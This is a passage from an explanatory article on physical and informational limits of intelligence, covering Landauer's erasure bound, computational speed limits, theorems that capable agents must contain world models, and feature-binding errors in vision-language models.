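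An agent may still have trouble working out how far to trust its predictions. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) considers a consistent reasoner that a program could imitate, making predictions about deterministic environments in which small errors grow. It sketches a proof that the reasoner cannot compute, for all such environments, how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate. That would require checking its predictions from every starting state and for every length of time. The result rules out a single method for all such environments, but not a good estimate for one of them. Weather services, for example, can estimate how far ahead their forecasts are reliable by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed.

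Wolpert's limits hold under any laws of physics but concern specially constructed questions. Particular laws can also prevent an observer from learning ordinary facts. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) describes a deterministic toy world of particles with positions and momenta. An observer is also made of particles, and some of its variables serve as its record. It can learn about an object only by interacting with it, but an interaction that copies the object's position into the record also changes the object's momentum, by an amount that depends on the initial state of the observer's apparatus.

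Suppose that a measurement must give the same result when repeated. An observer with only partial information about its apparatus can then learn at most half of the object's variables, such as the positions but not the momenta. This holds even if the observer's record includes its own complete state. The result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the toy world has no quantum mechanics. Gonda and colleagues also find that predicting an object's later state is generally harder than finding out its earlier one. Unlike Wolpert's theorems, these results depend on which interactions the toy world permits, so they would have to be worked out again for a world with other laws.

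### The heat of erasing a bit

Computing inside the world also takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$Q = kT\ln 2$$

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. The argument, as set out by Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The difference between the two cases can't simply vanish, so it passes into the microscopic motion of the surrounding molecules. This increases their entropy by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T corresponds to kT ln 2 of heat.

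Landauer's bound on the minimum heat a computation must release applies to transistors and neurons alike, but only to steps that lose information. In the 1950s John von Neumann had speculated, wrongly, that every logical operation must release this much heat. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output reveals its input. An AND gate does lose information, because an output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs.

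A computer can avoid the loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which don't change. Applying the gate a second time restores the original state. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The computer has to store intermediate results, but it can copy out the answer and then run its steps backwards to clear its memory. In principle the heat per step can be made as small as desired, but the computer has to run more slowly as the heat approaches zero.

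### Energy and speed

In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that quantum mechanics limits how fast any system, living or artificial, can process information. Bremermann's limit for a system of mass m is usually given as

$$\frac{mc^2}{h} \ \text{ bits per second},$$

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Lloyd reports several criticisms of the derivation, among them that it misreads the uncertainty relation between energy and time. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the subject, calls its validity "largely disputed".

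Lloyd's own bound relies on a theorem that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. A quantum system whose average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time of h/4E to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. The system is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, in proportions pₙ. After a time t, the overlap between its new state and its original one has the real part

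$$\sum_n p_n \cos\frac{2\pi E_n t}{h} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} - \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_n p_n \sin\frac{2\pi E_n t}{h} .$$

The inequality holds because cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for x ≥ 0. The last sum is, apart from its sign, the imaginary part of the overlap. Two states are fully distinguishable only if the real and imaginary parts of their overlap are both zero. The inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E).

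If every elementary operation takes the computer to a distinguishable state, it can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} = \frac{4E}{h}$$

operations per second, where ħ is h/2π. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram computer that devotes all the energy in its mass, E = mc², to computing, and obtains 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is four times the number from Bremermann's formula, although Bremermann counted bits. The bound doesn't depend on the computer's architecture. Dividing the energy among a thousand gates makes each of them a thousand times slower, so the total stays the same. For inherently serial problems, it is better to concentrate the energy in a few fast gates. In Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, a second bound limits memory to S/(k ln 2) bits, where S is the system's entropy.

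The speed bound also applies to reversible computing, because the E in the formula is the energy the computer has, not the energy it uses up. Flipping a bit is reversible and need not release heat, but it still moves the system to a state distinguishable from the previous one, which takes time.

The argument has a gap, however, because the theorem limits the number of distinguishable states a system passes through, not the number of operations it performs. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows the difference by describing a quantum computer whose clock is spread over a wide range of steps at once. As this spread-out state drifts forward, it passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many gates the computation contains. The whole computation takes about as long as the theorem requires for flipping one bit.

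Longer computations need a larger clock, and in Jordan's simplest version each step adds one quantum bit. He concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that proving a speed limit would also require limits on how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can send that information. Lloyd's formula is therefore a sound estimate for computers that move through a series of distinguishable states, but it isn't a law for every possible machine.

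### What 20 watts could pay for

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. Body temperature is about 310 degrees above absolute zero, so erasing a bit there costs at least

$$1.38\times10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3.0\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}.$$

Twenty watts would therefore pay for up to 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

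For comparison, suppose the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and that a signal crosses each one about once a second on average. These rough figures give between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At the brain's energy use, Landauer's bound would permit roughly 7 million to 70 million bit erasures per event. A synaptic event may well do more work than erasing a single bit, but even if each one did the work of a thousand erasures, the brain would use thousands of times more energy than the minimum.

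The speed bound is even further away. By Lloyd's formula, a system with 20 joules available for logic could perform about 10³⁵ operations per second. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that biological information processing runs far below this bound, except in the first steps of photosynthesis.

These figures are strong evidence that human intelligence is not close to a limit set by the physics of energy. A machine can also use more than 20 watts and be larger than a skull. But engineers may not be able to close the gap, because reliable memory, fast switching and signal transport all take more energy than Landauer's minimum, and nobody knows how much of the excess a practical design could avoid.

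Ten million times as many operations would not make a system ten million times as capable, either. They would let the exact method for the travelling salesperson problem handle only about 82 cities instead of 60. A ceiling on ability could come from the amount of computation the problems require or from missing data, rather than from heat.

### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures of how efficiently a system turns energy into intelligence, one for learning and one for control. The learning measure is

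$$\eta = \frac{I(W_{\text{after}};\, Z \mid W_{\text{before}})}{E} .$$

Z describes the environment, W is the agent's internal state before or after a period of learning, and E is the energy the agent uses. The numerator is the number of bits about Z that the agent has newly stored. For example, a robot gains 3 bits when it finds out which of eight equally likely floor plans a building has. If this takes 6 joules, its efficiency is half a bit per joule.

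The measure for control uses empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its later observations. If the robot can reliably reach any of eight rooms that it can tell apart, its empowerment is 3 bits, whether or not it ever visits them. Takahashi and Hayashi divide empowerment by the energy the actions are expected to use.

For learning, they derive a benchmark from Landauer's bound. An agent can't store more information about the environment than it stores about its data, and an existing theorem limits the latter by the heat released plus any increase in the entropy of the agent's memory. If the agent keeps reusing the same memory, the memory's entropy doesn't change on average, so learning each bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, the agent can therefore learn at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

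The bound depends on the agent reusing its memory. Suppose an agent receives a blank register of n bits, and the energy used to blank it isn't counted. The agent can copy n bits about the environment into the register with reversible gates while releasing arbitrarily little heat, so its bits per joule have no upper limit. Counting the energy used to prepare the register restores the bound. For control, Takahashi and Hayashi describe the same figure only as a plausible yardstick and don't prove a corresponding limit.

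Their example from AI uses two versions of Pythia, an openly available family of language models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. On a standard test, the larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode each token and the smaller one 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure isn't directly comparable with the benchmark because it measures compression of a test text, and a text a thousand times longer would have made it a thousand times larger.

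A fairer comparison uses the storage capacity of the weights. The larger model's billion weights, at 16 bits each, can store at most 16 billion bits, and training it took about 7.3 billion joules. It therefore learned at most about 2 bits per joule, which is still some 20 orders of magnitude below the benchmark.

The benchmark limits how much an agent can learn per joule, but the agent can learn more by using more energy. The benchmark also doesn't limit how well the agent uses what it has learned. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that an agent may store a great deal of information about its environment and still fail to reach its goals.

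## What any broadly capable agent must contain

Several theorems address whether an agent could succeed at many different tasks while storing very little information about its environment. They assume only that the agent performs well across a wide range of tasks, and show what information it must then hold. They don't depend on the agent's architecture, so they would apply equally to a neural network, an animal or a giant lookup table.

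Researchers have long disagreed about what a broadly capable agent must contain. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal picture of its surroundings. Many AI systems since then have learned which actions lead to reward without any component that predicts the actions' effects. Model-based systems have such a component and use its predictions to plan.

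### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby gave an early answer in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem is much weaker than the 1970 paper's title. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Choosing at random between actions with different outcomes would make the outcome less predictable than always taking the better action. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed assignment of actions to states as a model of the system.

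However, a policy may assign the same action to every state. If the goal is to keep a room always dark, a shutter that never opens achieves it in any weather, but studying the shutter wouldn't help anyone predict the weather. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

Another older approach starts from rational choice. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had beliefs about the world and maximised expected utility according to them. But these beliefs only have to fit the agent's choices, so they may be false. One can even assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random.

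In 2021 AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a programme to find better results, which he called selection theorems. A selection theorem shows that agents need a certain internal structure to perform well across a broad range of tasks. Any process that selects for performance, such as evolution or training, then also selects for that structure.

### Coping with a changed world

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that have to keep performing well when their surroundings change. For example, suppose a fault in a factory machine turns on a warning light, and an inspector earns a point for each machine correctly judged faulty or sound. The inspector's verdict does not affect the machine, and the theorems cover only decisions that likewise do not affect the agent's surroundings.

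Past records of faults and lights show that the two go together, but not which causes which. Now an electrician wires the light permanently on and tells the inspector. If faults cause the light, the light no longer helps identify faulty machines, and the inspector should rely on how common faults are. If the light caused the faults, nearly every machine would now be faulty. An inspector that responds correctly to changes like this must have the direction of cause and effect right.

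Such changes can also reveal probabilities. Suppose engineers deliberately break a randomly chosen share q of the machines, and the inspector can't see the lights. If a share p would have been faulty anyway, the share of faulty machines is now q + (1 − q)p. The best verdict changes from "sound" to "faulty" when that share reaches one half. If the inspector's verdict changes at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2.

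Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this type, the best responses to all such changes and mixtures of changes determine the complete network of causes that affect the agent's reward, including the probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible policy, its responses determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to respond well. In simulations, they recovered causal models from agents' decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

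### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns an agent that pursues different goals in one world. This world has finitely many states, and in each state every action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probabilities of moving between states under each action.

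A goal is a series of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest series. An agent has regret at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible policy succeeds}).$$

For example, with δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time.

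The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. For example, a robot stands next to a lever that opens a hatch 35 percent of the time. The robot can close the hatch and try again as often as it likes. An experimenter who doesn't know the 35 percent asks the robot either to press the left button and then have the hatch open at most k times in 20 pulls, or to press the right button and then have it open more than k times. The robot has to press a button before its first pull, so its choice is a bet on how often the lever will work. The experimenter tries every k from 0 to 20 and records only which button the robot presses. The chances of success near the middle of the range are as follows.

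| k | Left button: at most k openings | Right button: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% |

A perfect robot presses the right button up to k = 6 and the left button from k = 7. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average, so the experimenter estimates the lever's probability as 7/20, or 35 percent. This estimate matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, since a lever that works 36 percent of the time would produce the same switch.

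An imperfect robot can sometimes choose the worse button. With δ = 0.2, it can do so only at values of k where that button's chance is at least 80 percent of the other's. No k meets that condition here, so the switch still comes at 7. With δ = 0.5, the robot may press either button at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 30 and 40 percent.

For a transition with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

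$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The square root appears because the number of openings in N pulls typically differs from its average by an amount proportional to √N, and the robot's leeway covers a range of about that size. Dividing by the number of pulls gives an error of order 1/√n. The goals in the example have a depth of 41, with two subgoals for each pull and one for the button. At that depth, the bound on a perfect robot's error is about 11 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point requires a depth of about 4,550. If the regret is very small, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

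For any fixed δ below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. So even an agent that usually fails at long goals must contain an accurate model, as long as its chance of success never drops below some fixed fraction of the best possible.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues consider agents that always choose the action most likely to bring about a desired next state. These choices would also be optimal in any world where all actions are equally likely to produce each result, however high or low that likelihood is. The choices therefore don't limit what any particular probability could be. They show which action is at least as good as the others for each result, but not how often it works.

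To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues built a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then extracted a model of the world from each agent's choices. With goals based on 50 attempts, the average error fell from about 16 percentage points for the least experienced agents to about 3 for the most experienced. Beyond 50 attempts, longer goals hardly reduced the error further, probably because the procedure was by then recovering the agent's own model of the world, including its mistakes.

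The procedure had no access to the agents' internal models, but every agent in the experiment was model-based, so its success doesn't show that agents without an explicit model acquire one in training. More encouragingly, the procedure worked even though every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless. Low average regret seemed to be enough for the procedure to succeed.

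### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof requires an agent that never chooses at random and always sees the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. An agent that chooses at random may press either button, so the experimenter looks for the k at which the left button becomes the more likely choice. In the lever example, a deterministic robot with δ = 0.2 has to switch at k = 7. A robot that randomises may favour either button at k = 6 and k = 7 with the same regret, so the estimate is less precise.

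The regret must also be below one half. A robot that chooses a button by tossing a coin, and then carries out its choice, succeeds half the time for every k. Its regret is therefore at most one half, but its choices contain no information about the lever.

Cifuentes also found much simpler test goals. The original goals combine a huge number of alternatives, because seven openings in 20 pulls can come in 77,520 orders. The new goals have two options, such as eight openings in a row or 20 failures in a row. With the 35 percent lever, eight openings have a chance of about 1 in 4,400 and 20 failures about 1 in 5,500, so a perfect robot aims for the openings, but it would prefer 20 failures to nine openings. From these two choices alone, an experimenter can work out that the lever's probability is between 34.6 and 36.5 percent. For deterministic agents with regret below one half, the error is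 of order (log n)/n. But the agent has to choose well between two outcomes it would almost never achieve, and ordinary training gives it little reason to learn this.

The theorem for hidden states implies that a sufficiently good agent must contain the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this depends on how the framework defines goals. Goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after the first choice the agent can wander at random until it happens to have made the required attempts. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A time penalty might also make the theorem false.

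### Good performance on average

A single hopeless goal is enough to violate the condition in these theorems. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of test goals, and allows agents to choose at random. The key step is a formula for bets with two possible answers. If the better answer is right with probability 1/2 + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret is

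$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an event with an 80 percent chance, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent with an average regret of 1 percent on such bets therefore picks the wrong side at most about 1.3 percent of the time. When the chance is close to 50 percent, wrong bets add almost no regret, so regret is weak evidence of how often the agent picks the wrong side. In the fully observed setting, Nayebi combines many of these bets and proves that if average regret is low, the average error of the extracted model is also low.

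However, an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about its particular world. Suppose a world has 1,000 states and every action has one certain result, so that for each state and action, 999 of the 1,000 possible next states have probability zero. Suppose also that an agent always bets that a transition will be rare, then moves at random until it has made enough attempts. It is wrong only about the one transition that occurs, so its average regret is about 0.1 percent, even though it would make the same choices in every world. Nayebi's bound still holds, because a model that gives every transition a probability of zero has an average error of only 0.1 percentage points. The theorem is therefore informative about a large world only if the regret is extremely low.

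When part of the world's state is hidden, Nayebi excludes such agents by requiring each of the two answers to be clearly right in at least some minimum share of the tests. Simple bets then show whether a probability is above or below 50 percent, but not its size, since chances of 60 and 90 percent lead to the same bet. Offering a lottery as the alternative gives a closer estimate. If an agent prefers betting on an event to a lottery that wins 65 percent of the time, but not to one that wins 75 percent, it treats the event as about 70 percent likely. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, this method's typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

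Nayebi also finds that an agent can be perfect at achieving goals without containing the answer to what would have happened otherwise. For example, a lamp might be controlled by two buttons and a hidden coin toss. In one world, the toss alone decides whether the lamp lights. In another, the second button reverses the effect of the toss. If someone presses the first button and the lamp lights, the second button would also have lit it in the first world but not in the second. Yet each button lights the lamp half the time in both worlds, so no difference in performance could distinguish them.

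### What an agent has to remember

An agent also needs to remember relevant history to keep its regret low. Suppose an agent at a road junction has to bet on whether the bridge ahead is open. The chance that it is open is 20 percent after a night of storms and 80 percent otherwise, but the junction looks the same in both cases. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories bets the same way after both, even if it randomises. If the histories are equally common, its average regret is 37.5 percent, however it bets. Nayebi proves more generally that the minimum regret depends on how often the agent's memory fails to distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

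One corollary of this theorem is that if the tests fall into separate groups, such as some about bridges and others about the weather, an agent with low enough regret must keep the distinctions that matter in every group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It is weaker than modularity in the usual sense, because a single tangled memory that kept all the distinctions would qualify. The corollary covers rare groups only if average regret is very low, since an agent can do badly on 1 percent of its tests without much effect on its average.

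Another corollary is that when an agent's current observation doesn't reveal a condition that changes which bets are right, such as whether food is scarce, the agent needs a persistent internal variable to track it. Nayebi compares these variables to "functional primitives of emotion", but makes no claim about feelings. Under further assumptions, two agents with low regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, which is one possible reason for similarities between networks and brains.

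*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work in several settings but doesn't know which one it is in. The paper proves that if two settings require different actions at the same place, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must arrive there with different memories in each.

A small maze called ForkWorld illustrates this. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must reach the upper or lower end, as instructed. In one setting the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. The agent can find out which setting it is in only by trying the controls. Networks without memory reached the correct end 19 percent of the time, even though always entering the same arm would have achieved 50 percent. The two settings required opposite actions for the same input, so training never settled on either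 action, and the networks often failed to commit to an arm. Networks with memory succeeded 75 to 88 percent of the time. A network without memory that received the setting as an input always succeeded.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the setting from the networks' internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, they couldn't do this for any of the networks. After a network had entered an arm and come back, they could identify the setting with 97 to 100 percent accuracy if the network had memory, but only at chance if it didn't.

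No agent can meet the theorem's condition in this maze. An agent has no information about the controls when it arrives, so it must guess its first move, and in at least one of the settings that guess lowers its performance by more than the theorem allows. The experiment still shows that memory lets an agent correct a wrong guess. Missing information also doesn't explain every failure. A network with both memory and knowledge of the setting succeeded only 78 percent of the time, because the same training method worked less reliably for that kind of network.

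### In what sense the agent contains a model

Richens and colleagues show that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. They say this doesn't prove that the agent uses a model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. A lookup table with a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model by this definition, even though no part of it would look like a map. So Brooks could still be right that a capable machine needs no explicit representation. He would be wrong only if he meant that the machine's behaviour need not contain any information about how the world works.

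A sceptic might object that the test goals are really questions about probabilities. A robot that bets correctly on whether a hatch will open more than seven times in 20 must have information about the lever, almost by definition. Cifuentes makes a similar observation about the version with hidden states, where only the agent's first choice takes any reasoning. The objection is largely right and makes the theorem less surprising, but a fully general agent should be able to handle such goals. The proof needs only about n of them for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect other sets of simple tasks to be enough too. It is still unknown whether everyday tasks require an agent to contain as much information.

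The procedure may also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent has an excellent model but plans badly, it will make poor choices, and the extracted model will be poor too. Researchers who examine a network's internal activity might still find the good model. Conversely, if an agent acts almost optimally according to a mistaken model, the procedure recovers the mistakes.

The agent must have the information when it chooses. In a world it has never seen, AIXI doesn't yet contain the transition probabilities and would do badly on the robot's first bet, but it could learn them by pulling the lever a few hundred times. If an agent may explore before its failures count, the theorem requires only that it can learn the model in the time available.

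### How much real agents need

The theorem does not apply to specialised agents, just as it does not apply to short-sighted ones. Its condition covers every goal up to a certain depth, while a heating controller has only one job. Even broadly capable agents may know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, a perfect agent at depth 1,001 has an error bound of 0.14 percentage points, more than the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such an agent can distinguish a rare accident from an impossible one.

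An agent that stays in one world also needs less causal knowledge than one that must adapt to change. In the factory, an agent that only has to predict what follows its own actions doesn't need to know whether the fault causes the light or the light causes the fault, unless somebody might rewire the machine. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

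Real agents probably don't satisfy the strict condition. The agents in the 20-state experiment didn't, and the real world is far larger, changes over time and is mostly hidden. On the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had regret close to 1, because they almost always failed and a perfect solver never does. Theorems about average regret are more relevant to such systems, but applying them would require measuring regret on suitable sets of tasks. The theorems' conclusions also cover only what those tasks test.

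### The limit on agents without a model

The theorems also imply that errors in an agent's world model limit what it can do. Suppose the model extracted from an agent's choices is wrong by 10 percentage points about a transition that occurs half the time. By the bound of Richens and colleagues, (n − 1)(1 − δ) can then be at most 2 × 0.25/0.01, which is 50. At depth n = 101, δ must therefore be at least one half, so for some goal the agent succeeds at most half as often as the best policy would. Adding layers, loops or a chain of thought can't remove this limit unless it also improves the information behind the agent's choices.

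The limit applies only to ignorance of the probabilities, because chance itself causes no regret. An agent that knows a coin is fair loses half its bets, but no policy could do better.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a broadly capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. The limits on learning from finite data therefore also limit what an agent can do. To estimate a probability near one half to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, a learner needs about 10,000 observations. A world with 1,000 states and ten actions has 10,000 combinations of state and action, so a learner that treated each one separately would need about 100 million observations. An inductive bias that lets the learner apply what it learns in one state to similar states could greatly reduce this number, but only if the states are similar in the way the learner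 assumes.

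## Why people and vision-language models lose track of several objects at once

A learner can use similarities between objects only if it represents what the objects have in common. A network that represents red in the same way for every object can apply what it learns about red triangles to red umbrellas. But some cognitive scientists argue that a system that reuses features will mix them up when it handles several objects at once. Much of their evidence comes from mistakes common to people in a hurry and vision-language models, which are AI models that work with both images and text.

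### What people see at a glance

Most people can see at a glance that there are three coins on a table, but they have to count eleven. Quick estimates are reliable up to about four objects, or as many as six in some studies. Beyond that, people make mistakes unless they count one at a time.

People can also mix up the features of separate objects. To see a green square beside a red circle, the brain has to link green with the square and red with the circle. Researchers call the question of how it does this the binding problem. When people have to answer quickly or divide their attention, they sometimes report a red square that wasn't there. In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that the brain registers simple features such as colour across the whole scene at once, but has to attend to one place at a time to join them.

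Search times fit this idea. Adding more black Ts doesn't slow people down when they look for a red T among them. A red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find as the number of letters grows, because neither its colour nor its shape is unique. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) uses human data from similar searches for comparison. In those data, each extra item added about 9 milliseconds when the target was present and 26 when it was absent. Someone who checks items one at a time can stop on finding the target, but has to check many more to be sure it isn't there.

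### The same tests on models

Earlier research had tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, combines features correctly. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of models on several classic tasks. In one, they asked GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find a target among 4 to 50 other objects. All four always succeeded when the target had a unique colour. When it shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

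The models also counted well up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply at six or more. Four image generators had similar trouble when asked to draw an exact number of animals or foods.

Campbell and colleagues then varied how many features the objects shared. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. In another test, the models had to list the colour and shape of each object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They made more errors in scenes with more "feature triplets". An example of a triplet is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which a model might misread as containing a yellow X.

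The listing test is better evidence of wrongly joined features than the counting test. If all the objects are identical, swapping their colours changes nothing, so the counting errors must have another source. The models were instructed to describe each object before giving the total, and a model can easily lose its place in a list of twelve identical red circles. This instruction also makes the comparison with people less exact, since a model that writes a description first isn't answering at a glance.

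Splitting up a scene often helped the models. In 200 puzzles, a model saw three pairs of shapes and had to choose which of the other two pairs had the same pattern of matching and differing features as the first. When each pair came as a separate image, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91 to 99 percent, and its accuracy at naming all the colours and shapes rose from 85 to 100 percent. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 56 to 60 percent, a change within the margin of error, and remained not far above chance. Gemini named all the features correctly in both versions, so binding doesn't explain its difficulty with the puzzles.

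### How shared features interfere

Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, square and circle, and each unit is active whenever its feature appears anywhere in the image. A green square and a red circle activate all four units, and so do a red square and a green circle. Later layers receive the same input from both scenes and can't distinguish them. If no two objects share a colour or shape, two objects allow two pairings of colour with shape, five allow 120, and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

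Handling the objects one at a time removes the ambiguity. In the first scene, the network registers green and square together, then red and circle. In the second, it registers red and square together, then green and circle.

A network could instead have a separate unit for every combination. A green square and a red circle would then activate different units from a red square and a green circle, even if the network processed both objects at once. The disadvantage is the number of units:

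| Features to represent | Units with shared features | Units with one per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| 15 colours, 15 shapes | 30 | 225 |
| 15 colours, 15 shapes, 100 positions | 130 | 22,500 |
| 10 properties with 10 values each | 100 | 10 billion |

The network would also have to learn about each combination separately. Its unit for purple umbrellas would have no connection to anything it had learned about other umbrellas.

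*No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, attributes people's limits to this trade-off. The title alludes to George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven", which noted that several mental abilities have almost the same limit. In another version of the paper, Frankland, Webb and Cohen report that one mathematical framework predicts people's errors in working memory, quick counting and ranking. They conclude that the mind gives up some capacity to process things at once in return for generalising efficiently.

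The four-unit example is too simple for a transformer, which typically divides an image into patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. The example also implies confusion when every object has its own colour and shape, and this is where the models counted best. Interference probably arises later, when the model uses attention to find an object by its features. Suppose the question is whether there is a green T, and each matching feature adds 2 to a patch's attention score. The green T scores 4, while a green L or a red T scores 2. Among 49 such distractors, the target receives

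$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 49\,e^2} \approx 13\%$$

of the attention. With a separate code for every combination, the distractors would score 0 and the target would receive 53 percent. A single green letter among red ones is easier to detect, because any trace of green is enough to answer the question.

### A test inside a model

Campbell and colleagues inferred from the errors that the models reuse features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined this directly in Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights. The researchers showed the model single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape and compared its internal activity for each pair of combinations. If every combination had its own code, the activity for a red L would be no more similar to that for a red T than to that for a blue H. The measured similarities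 had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. Two other models also fitted the shared-feature pattern better, with correlations of 0.83 versus 0.56 in one and 0.62 versus 0.46 in the other.

In the next test, Qwen2.5-VL received images of 50 letters. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Attention went mainly to the distractors that shared its colour or shape, as the proposed mechanism predicts, but the measurement doesn't show that this misdirected attention caused the errors.

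To help a vision-language model keep track of several objects, researchers trained it to point by writing down each object's coordinates, then its colour and shape, before answering. For comparison, they trained another copy to answer directly. After 2,000 training images with at most one target each, both copies were almost perfect on new images with one target. When the images contained more targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing model still did well. It also attended to distractors much less than before.

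In the counting task, the training images contained up to 10 objects and the test images 11 to 15. The pointing model still counted well on the test images, while the direct model's accuracy fell to zero. This drop is weak evidence about binding, because the direct model had never seen an answer above 10 in training. The pointing model numbered the objects as it listed them, so it only had to continue the numbering and repeat the last number. On photographs, the pointing model again did better than the direct model with larger numbers of objects, but both struggled even with numbers they had trained on.

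Writing more text doesn't fully explain the improvement, because models that wrote the same descriptions with dots in place of coordinates did worse. In Molmo, a model its developers had trained to point, Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the list. The model then continued from the later object and skipped those in between. Its attention therefore controlled which object it wrote about next, much as a person's attention moves from one object to another.

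### Results on newer models

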